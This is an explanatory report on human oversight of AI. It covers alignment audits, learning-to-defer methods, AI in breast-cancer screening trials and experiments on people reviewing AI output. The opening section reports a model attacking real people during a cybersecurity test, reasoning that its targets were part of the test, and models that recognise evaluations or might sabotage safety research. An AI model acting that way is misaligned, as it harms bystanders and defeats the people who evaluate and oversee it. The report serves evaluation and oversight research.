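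AISI came across the second kind of behaviour in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task during an AISI cybersecurity test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that, in repeated simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

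One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They separately examined whether the models could tell these scenarios from real use. But more capable models are also better at noticing small inconsistencies in the tests.

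Another remedy is white-box steering, which alters a model's internal activity during the test to see how its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for developers, notes that Anthropic did this with its Mythos Preview model, and argues that outside evaluators need the same access. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the argument is sound, because a model may detect that it is being tested even when its output doesn't mention it. Steering results also need checking. In AuditBench, steering for honesty produced false confessions, so the steering itself may cause any misbehaviour that follows.

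### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also combine audits with other evidence to argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hadn't noticed. It listed as a limitation that the models might recognize tests more often than the company believed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

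In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

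The reason for a model's safety rating matters more than the rating itself. A model judged safe because audits found its aims harmless may stay safe as it becomes more capable, but if it was judged safe because it couldn't do much damage, each improvement weakens that reassurance. A more capable model is also more likely to recognise an audit. Anthropic's report covered February to July 2026, and the company has released stronger models since.

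Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, did not test the models for this review, and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They could see the company's argument and had the expertise to judge it, but had no power over whether the models stayed in use.

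METR had deeper access for a later study of a different question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check those conclusions against the evidence.

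## Breast screening: from simulated referral to trials

Radiologists who work with an AI have an advantage over the auditors in the last section, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious scan was cancer. Screening programmes offer mammograms (breast X-rays) to women without symptoms. The German programme finds cancer in about six of every 1,000 women screened. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall her for more tests. Most of the hundreds of images a radiologist reads each week are normal, and many programmes are short of radiologists.

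An AI could decide the clear cases and leave the rest to radiologists. Whether this is safe depends partly on how well radiologists read the scans left to them. Researchers first estimated this from old records, and two large studies have since tested AI in working screening programmes.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* means training a rule that decides which cases a model handles and which go to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe such a system as two functions. A classifier h predicts the answer for a case x. A rule r equals 0 if the classifier decides the case and 1 if the expert does. The joint loss is

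L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here y is the right answer and m is the expert's answer. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The classifier's errors therefore count only on cases it decides, and the expert's only on cases the rule defers.

Suppose the classifier alone would make 80 errors in 1,000 cases, and the expert alone would make 60. Under the rule, the classifier decides 600 cases and makes 10 errors, while the expert decides the other 400 and makes 35. The joint loss is 45 errors in 1,000, or 4.5%, which is lower than either would achieve alone.

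The ideal rule defers a case when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to get it right. The classifier's confidence isn't enough to decide this, because the expert may do even worse on the cases where the classifier is unsure.

This version of the loss counts all errors equally and ignores the expert's time. Neither assumption suits screening. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows a larger penalty for a missed cancer than for a false alarm. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) also adds a penalty c for each case sent to the expert, so the best rule defers only if the expert would reduce the expected loss by at least c. If c is 0.01, the 400 referrals in the example add as much to the loss as four extra errors.

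Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier together with the rule for when to defer to the expert, by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training rewards the network for giving the right answer and for choosing "defer" when the expert was right. The network can then concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. In one test with 2,000 small training photographs, this system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a system that estimated the classifier's and the expert's reliability separately.

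Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that joint training makes the classifier weakest on the cases it usually hands over to experts. If half the radiologists are off sick, the classifier has to decide some of those cases itself. Joint training is also often impossible in medicine, where regulators may approve a fixed model that hospitals can't retrain. Designers can still add a deferral rule to the finished model.

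### Replaying old readings

Researchers can estimate how such a system would perform without running a trial. This *post hoc expert simulation* works as follows:

1. Collect old scans with known outcomes and the radiologists' recorded readings.
2. Run the AI on each scan to get a score for how suspicious it is.
3. Accept the AI's verdict on scans with very low or very high scores.
4. Use the recorded reading for every other scan.
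5. Compare the combined verdicts with the outcomes.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used this method on scans from the German programme. Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software, funded the work and supplied the AI. The table gives the results for two screening sites whose scans were not used to train the AI.

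| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI for clear cases, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but combining the two improved the result because the AI beat the radiologists on the scans where it was most confident. It correctly cleared 63% of scans as normal. However, high confidence isn't always a good guide, as the TikTok experiment showed.

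Changing the thresholds shifted the balance between sensitivity and specificity. One setting cleared 74% of scans and raised specificity to 95.9%, with sensitivity about the same as a radiologist's. Another cleared only 45% and treated more scans as suspicious, which raised sensitivity to 93.3% but lowered specificity to 91.0%.

These sensitivities measure a single reader against double reading. The data contained only cancers that screening had found, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. In the simulation, the AI could find a cancer that one radiologist had missed, but not one that both had missed.

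Google researchers took a similar approach with CoDoC, which they described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). They trained its deferral rule on past cases, using the AI's score, the clinicians' reading, and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinicians did better at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they did better. It smooths these estimates because, with few cancers in the data, many thresholds can fit equally well. The rule never uses the image, so it treats two scans with the same score alike, even if a radiologist would find one much easier to read.

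Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women. Doctors had diagnosed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months of the scan, including cancers that no reader had seen at screening. By this stricter standard, double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6%.

The researchers reported that CoDoC matched double reading on cancers found while cutting false positives by 25% and readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. However, the reported specificities, 96.9% for CoDoC and 96.1% for double reading, imply a smaller cut in false positives of about a fifth.

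A deferral rule can help only if people do better than the AI on some identifiable group of cases. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. It improved three of them but not the two most accurate. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers trained the rule on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score. Even then, deferral gained almost nothing. The best rule may therefore stop sending cases to people as an AI improves, at least if the rule uses only the AI's score.

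In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the CoDoC research as "purely theoretical". It used historical data, and no clinician worked with the system.

### Why five points matter

An invented example shows how much a replay depends on assuming that radiologists would read the referred scans as they did before. Of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer, and the radiologists originally found 49 of the cancers. In the replay, the AI clears 6,000 scans and refers the other 4,000 to the radiologists.

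| | Scans | Cancers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI | 6,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Referred to radiologists | 4,000 | 57 | 48 |
| Total | 10,000 | 60 | 48 |

The new arrangement finds one fewer cancer than the radiologists did and saves 60% of the reading. Many programmes might accept that trade-off, but the count of 48 cancers comes from readings the radiologists made while working through all 10,000 scans. Their sensitivity on the referred scans was 48 out of 57, or 84%. If it rose by five points under the new arrangement, they would find about 51 cancers, two more than originally. If it fell by five points, they would find about 45, four fewer.

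There are reasons to expect a change in either direction. Cancers make up 1.4% of the referred scans, compared with 0.6% of all scans, so radiologists who know this may look harder. They also have more time for each scan. But a day of only difficult images may be more tiring, and readers may rely too much on the AI, a risk the next section examines. The number of false alarms could change for the same reasons.

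A larger archive wouldn't solve this problem, because the uncertainty is about how radiologists would read under the new arrangement. Replaying a million scans would only give a more precise estimate of how they read under the old one.

Leibig and colleagues acknowledged that they had not modelled how people and the AI would interact. In practice, their system would show radiologists its verdicts on clear cases, and the simulation assumed that the radiologists would accept every one. The researchers argued that radiologists who corrected the AI's errors could only improve the results, which is true, but radiologists can also reject correct verdicts.

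### What else the records leave out

A replay at least uses real experts' decisions, whereas much research on learning to defer uses *synthetic experts*, programs that make errors at rates the researchers choose. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs in ten categories with a synthetic expert that was always right about some categories and guessed at random about the others. Alves and colleagues call such experts simplistic because real people's errors depend on many features of a case.

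Researchers use synthetic experts partly because most methods for teams of experts need every expert's answer to every training case, and few organisations have that data. Alves and colleagues' method needs only one expert's answer per case and stays within limits on each person's workload. It reduced the cost of errors in fraud detection by 8.4% on average, but they also had to test it on synthetic experts.

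Adding a fairer reviewer to a classifier can make the whole system less fair, depending on which cases the reviewer gets. Mozannar and Sontag showed this with the Davidson tweets from the dialect section and a simple synthetic expert that was 90% accurate on tweets in both African American English and other English. The classifier's false positive rate was 23 percentage points higher for African American English, and the expert's was 3 points higher. When a standard rule assigned each tweet to the classifier or the expert, whichever seemed more reliable, the gap for the whole system grew to 45 points.

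Outcomes are also missing for some women. A woman whom the programme doesn't recall has no biopsy, so nobody knows at the time whether she has cancer. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an outcome appears in the data only if an expert made a certain decision. Suppose an AI flags 100 old scans that both radiologists passed as normal. If 10 of the women had early cancers, a replay that treats all 100 as healthy counts those 10 correct flags as errors.

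Long follow-up reduces this problem, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or appear at the next screening. But a cancer found two years later may not have been visible on the original scan. Requiring follow-up also excludes some women. Leibig and colleagues counted a scan as normal only if the woman later had a normal screening, which left out women who had stopped attending or reached the upper age limit.

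The problem is worse where experts' opinions are the only labels. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies systems that learn from the same people they defer to. Suppose 70% of the experts can only guess about members of group A, the other 30% can only guess about group B, and all are otherwise perfect. Choosing experts at random gives 65% accuracy for group A and 85% for group B. Keswani and colleagues prove that training on the system's own decisions doesn't narrow this gap. Biopsies give breast screening a more independent check, although radiologists' readings still largely determine who gets one.

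Scanners, patients and software also change after researchers collect their data. Dvijotham and colleagues tested their breast screening AI at a US centre whose data it had not been trained on, and its accuracy fell. A deferral rule adjusted to local cases still did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone, and as few as 40 local cases were enough to improve the results. But the hospital has to know that the rule needs adjusting. Soen and colleagues note that simple rules based on a model's score can fail when the data change or when experts are good at only some kinds of case.

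### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study used a later version of Vara's AI, and Vara employees helped write the report.

Two radiologists still read every scan. They could use either their usual software or Vara's, which marked the least suspicious scans as normal in the list of scans to read. It also flagged the most suspicious scans, but only after a radiologist had judged them normal. It then showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. This alert resembles the remedy for anchoring in the last section, since the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The "normal" mark doesn't protect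 against anchoring in this way because it appears before the radiologist opens the scan.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, a rise of 17.6% (95% interval: 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower in the AI group, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but chance could explain this difference.

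The adjustment matters because radiologists chose the software themselves, often after seeing the AI's mark. Some read the scans marked "normal" in Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the others, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. The AI group therefore contained more easy scans. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without.

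Eisemann and colleagues had not foreseen this behaviour, so they changed their analysis to reweight the scans, giving the two groups the same mix of radiologists and the same share of scans marked "normal". The correction goes in the expected direction, since easy scans would have made the AI group's detection rate look too low. They also ran the analysis on a placebo, where the true effect should be zero, and found an effect of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This makes a large remaining bias unlikely, but a moderate one could still account for part of the 17.6%.

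The study also recorded how radiologists responded to the AI:

- **Alerts.** Radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 scans that they had judged normal. They changed their minds about 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers.
- **"Normal" marks.** The AI marked 154,891 scans in its group as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer.

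Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for real cancers. The women whose alerts were rejected got no immediate diagnosis from them, so until follow-up is complete, the study is missing the same outcomes as a replay.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. The one extra cancer found per 1,000 women included about 0.6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would become invasive, but others would never have caused harm, and women with those may have had unnecessary surgery. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. A better sign of benefit would be a fall in *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a scan that seemed normal.

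### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial in Sweden whose main outcome was interval cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two arms. In the control arm, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read the scan, and also helped them detect suspicious areas.

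| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced them. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. Radiologists also had less reading to do.

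The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so the published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, so higher sensitivity alone can't show that women were better off.

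More reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which makes it less likely that the AI mainly found harmless abnormalities. Screening with AI was also followed by fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones. The researchers present these counts as descriptive, and the numbers are too small to establish whether the AI mainly found harmless abnormalities.

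Randomisation avoids the German study's selection problem, because neither the women nor the radiologists chose who got AI. The trial also measures the effect of the whole arrangement, including any change in how radiologists read, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing which scans needed two readers and how much from help with detection.

### Simulation and measurement compared

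The simulations and the later studies tested different divisions of work, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| | Scans the AI rated least suspicious | Scans the AI was unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues (replay) | AI alone | One radiologist's recorded reading |
| CoDoC in the UK (replay) | AI alone | Recorded double reading |
| German study | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
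| Swedish trial | One radiologist | Mostly one radiologist (two read the scans rated most suspicious) |

The replays correctly predicted that people and AI could do better together than radiologists alone. They also closely predicted the share of scans the AI would put in each category. Vara used old scans to set its thresholds so that the AI would mark about 60% of scans as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. In the German study, it marked 56.7% as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, even though the company updated its models three times during the study.

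The assumptions about radiologists' behavior were much less accurate. Leibig and colleagues' simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every alert, but in the German study they rejected more than half. They also sent about 5% of the "normal" scans to a consensus conference, while the simulation assumed they would send none. Detection improved in the German study, but because of these differences, its results can't confirm the simulated gains of 2.6 points in sensitivity and 1.0 point in specificity.

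The replay also underestimated what AI could add. It counted double reading as perfect, so it could not show any improvement on two radiologists. In both later studies, screening with AI found more cancers than double reading did.

Neither study tested leaving most scans unread, which gave the largest reduction in reading work in the replays. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect by recalculating their results as if nobody had read the scans marked "normal". In this estimate, reading work fell by 56.7%, while recalls were 15% lower and detection was 16.7% higher than in the control group. But this calculation is also a replay, because it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study.

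A screening programme would have to weigh that uncertainty against the time needed to keep reading every scan. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan marked "normal" in Vara's software. At that speed, reading all 154,891 such scans in the AI group twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers they found. Radiologists could probably find more cancers by spending those hours on the suspicious scans, provided they read those scans at least as well without the easy ones.

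## Checking a fallible AI: two randomised experiments

The German radiologists rejected more than half of the AI's alerts, and nobody can say how often they were right to do so until follow-up is complete. Researchers can answer such questions sooner if they know every correct answer and decide in advance which of the AI's suggestions will be wrong. Two teams did this in randomised experiments, one with online workers checking figures from company reports and the other with physicians classifying heart sounds.

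### Emissions figures

In *pre-annotation*, an AI proposes a label or value and a person accepts or corrects it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures this way. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with one figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models make on this task.

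They varied three things:

- **Effort.** Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were all right for half the participants and all wrong for the other half.
- **Pay.** Half were offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

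The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight groups these combinations make. They scored only the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone and had four wrong suggestions and three right ones. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

| | Wrong figures accepted | Right figures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
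| Having to type the correct value | More | Fewer | 68%, compared with 66% without typing |
| Three wrong suggestions at the start | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bonus | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Favourable attitude to AI (not randomised) | More | Fewer | Lower |

The small difference in accuracy from typing disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work made people less willing to reject any figure, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. If a false alarm only leads someone to look again, while a missed error ends up in a public database, the typing requirement did harm even though accuracy didn't fall. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, but they did not test this.

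The lack of an effect from first impressions is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites both this experiment and research in which early experience with a system strongly affected later behaviour. Three tables may have been too few to change anyone's mind, or participants may have judged each table afresh. The bonus may have been too small, and it couldn't give people knowledge they lacked. Participants caught 82% of misspelt values and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

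The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. It does show that reviewers make two kinds of mistake, whose combined effect depends on how good the AI is.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. Reviewers accept a share *u* of its wrong answers (undercorrection) and reject a share *o* of its right ones (overcorrection). Assume that they fix every error they catch, and that every false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one. The share of wrong answers after review is then

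(1 − a)u + a·o

Without review it would be 1 − a. Review therefore helps only if

(1 − a)(1 − u) > a·o

The left side is the share of answers that reviewers fix, and the right side is the share they spoil. The two are equal when a = (1 − u) / (1 − u + o). If reviewers miss 35% of errors and reject 20% of right answers, a is 0.65 / 0.85, so review stops helping once the AI is right about 76% of the time.

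| AI accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 260 | 120 | 260 |
| 76% | 240 | 156 | 152 | 236 |
| 90% | 100 | 65 | 180 | 215 |
| 98% | 20 | 13 | 196 | 203 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but in the last row they have 980 chances to spoil a right answer and only 20 to fix a wrong one. To improve accuracy there, they would have to reject fewer than 1.3% of right answers. They could also be worth having if each error they fix matters at least about 15 times as much as each one they introduce.

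This calculation may overstate the harm of false alarms. If a rejected answer goes to a second person who finds the correct value, a false alarm takes extra time but the final answer is still correct. The split that Beck and colleagues suggest would work this way, as does the consensus conference in German breast screening.

It probably underestimates missed errors, because *u* is unlikely to stay the same as the AI improves. Developers may eliminate simple slips first and leave the errors that take expertise to spot. If reviewers caught only 31% of the remaining errors and still rejected 20% of right answers, review would stop helping once the AI's accuracy reached 61%. People also miss more of whatever they are looking for when it is rare, as a good AI's errors are. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*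 (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes how it leads annotators to overlook rare cases of fraud, product defects and disease.

Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favours people who reject many suggestions. Suppose sceptics miss 25% of errors and reject 25% of right answers, while enthusiasts miss 45% and reject 10%. By the formula, sceptics would be wrong 25% of the time on the seven tables and enthusiasts 30%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, sceptics would still be wrong 25% of the time, but enthusiasts only 13.5%. An employer who hired sceptics because of this experiment might therefore get worse results from a good AI.

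These calculations require a right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators on tasks where several answers were plausible. They report that reviewing a language model's labels can change the distribution of the labels people give. If people's labels move towards the model's, a test that scores the model against those labels will overstate its performance.

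### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Reviewers may also have to notice when a system they have learned to trust is getting worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians, a group that included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but controlled its recommendations so that it got worse in steps. It was correct on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the pictures of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

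Half the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This second procedure is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a case before they can accept a suggestion. Cognitive forcing also seemed a promising remedy for the experts who checked feature labels.

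In the first ten recordings, the physicians' final answers were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the last ten, where every recommendation was wrong, the final answers were right 58% of the time, so the physicians followed bad advice in the other 42% of cases. The unaided accuracy of the physicians who answered first did not decline significantly. In the last three blocks, the final answers were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than those unaided answers. Physicians and AI together did not do better than both the AI alone and physicians alone in any block.

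Judging first did not help. In the last ten recordings, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the evidence that judging first does harm is weaker.

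The physicians who judged first formed their own opinions, which were often correct, and then gave them up. Their confidence in those first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though the answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made physicians doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

Six of the 48 reported a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly. People can also perceive changes that didn't happen. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a simulated program that located objects in images. Participants thought it became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed. When the task was to choose the words that best identified a text's topic, participants thought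 the system was improving, although its accuracy was also constant.

A log of disagreements between physicians and the AI could reveal a drop in the AI's accuracy more reliably than anyone's impressions. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree on 26% of recordings. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, they will disagree on 50%. A hospital could detect that change within a few hundred cases, even if none of its physicians had noticed it. This only works if physicians record an answer before they see the AI's, so judging first could be worth the extra time even where it doesn't improve the individual decision. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

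A laboratory test with no patient to examine may underrate physicians, who would normally have other evidence. But few real systems would fail so completely within 40 cases, and a slower decline would be harder to notice. Physicians on a ward would also have less time and more distractions.

### People and AI compared with either alone

The heart-sound results fit a pattern across many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Both analyses measure differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual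 scores.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, combining them gave a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better than the AI, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

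Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. Both tasks used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. If that is right, human review will add less as AI overtakes people at more tasks, unless the reviewers have evidence the AI doesn't.

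These averages don't settle how well oversight works. The experiments vary widely, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis could be compared with AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Many of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers were correct. Only ten papers included such feedback, which reviewers need in order to learn when the AI is wrong.

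### Losing the skill to check

The opposite worry is that people who use AI for a long time get worse at the task, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after clinics introduced it, in a study that Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4% after. The HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

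This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

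| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, after adjusting for differences between patients. However, the trial doesn't rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the fall Budzyń and colleagues found. The doctors also averaged fewer than 200 colonoscopies each with AI, which may be too few for skills to fade. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the size of any loss is still unknown.

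Even a modest loss would matter for oversight, because people add most when they are better than the AI and are especially needed when it fails.

### Which remedies worked, and when

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Highlighting the cell a figure came from would probably have helped Beck and colleagues' participants spot a wrong year, but it would have done little for someone who didn't understand the rules.

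Explanations may also need to come with feedback. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 2024 data, studies that gave people both explanations and the correct answers showed a gain of 0.30 over the better of people or AI alone, while studies that gave explanations without the answers showed a loss of 0.31. This is only a promising lead, because no study had varied feedback at random and the estimated gain could be due to chance. Prompt feedback is also impossible in some jobs; a bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

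Cognitive forcing has worked better outside the heart-sound study. According to *AI Watchdog*, it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make separate decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on wrong suggestions after they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. But people often found the most effective versions the most frustrating, which makes them hard to keep up through a long shift. Three forcing methods also failed with 373 participants who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

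The record may be mixed because forcing makes people form an opinion but doesn't make them trust it. If so, forcing should work best when people have good reason to trust their own answer. The researchers had told the physicians that the AI was nearly always right, and most of the physicians reported no decline, even though the mismatched pictures were a clue.

Telling people in advance that the AI makes mistakes can help with this. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, though the participants were non-experts in a simulated medical task. But warnings did not prevent discrimination in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment. General training may not be enough either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial in which a language model's wrong advice still misled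 physicians trained in AI literacy.

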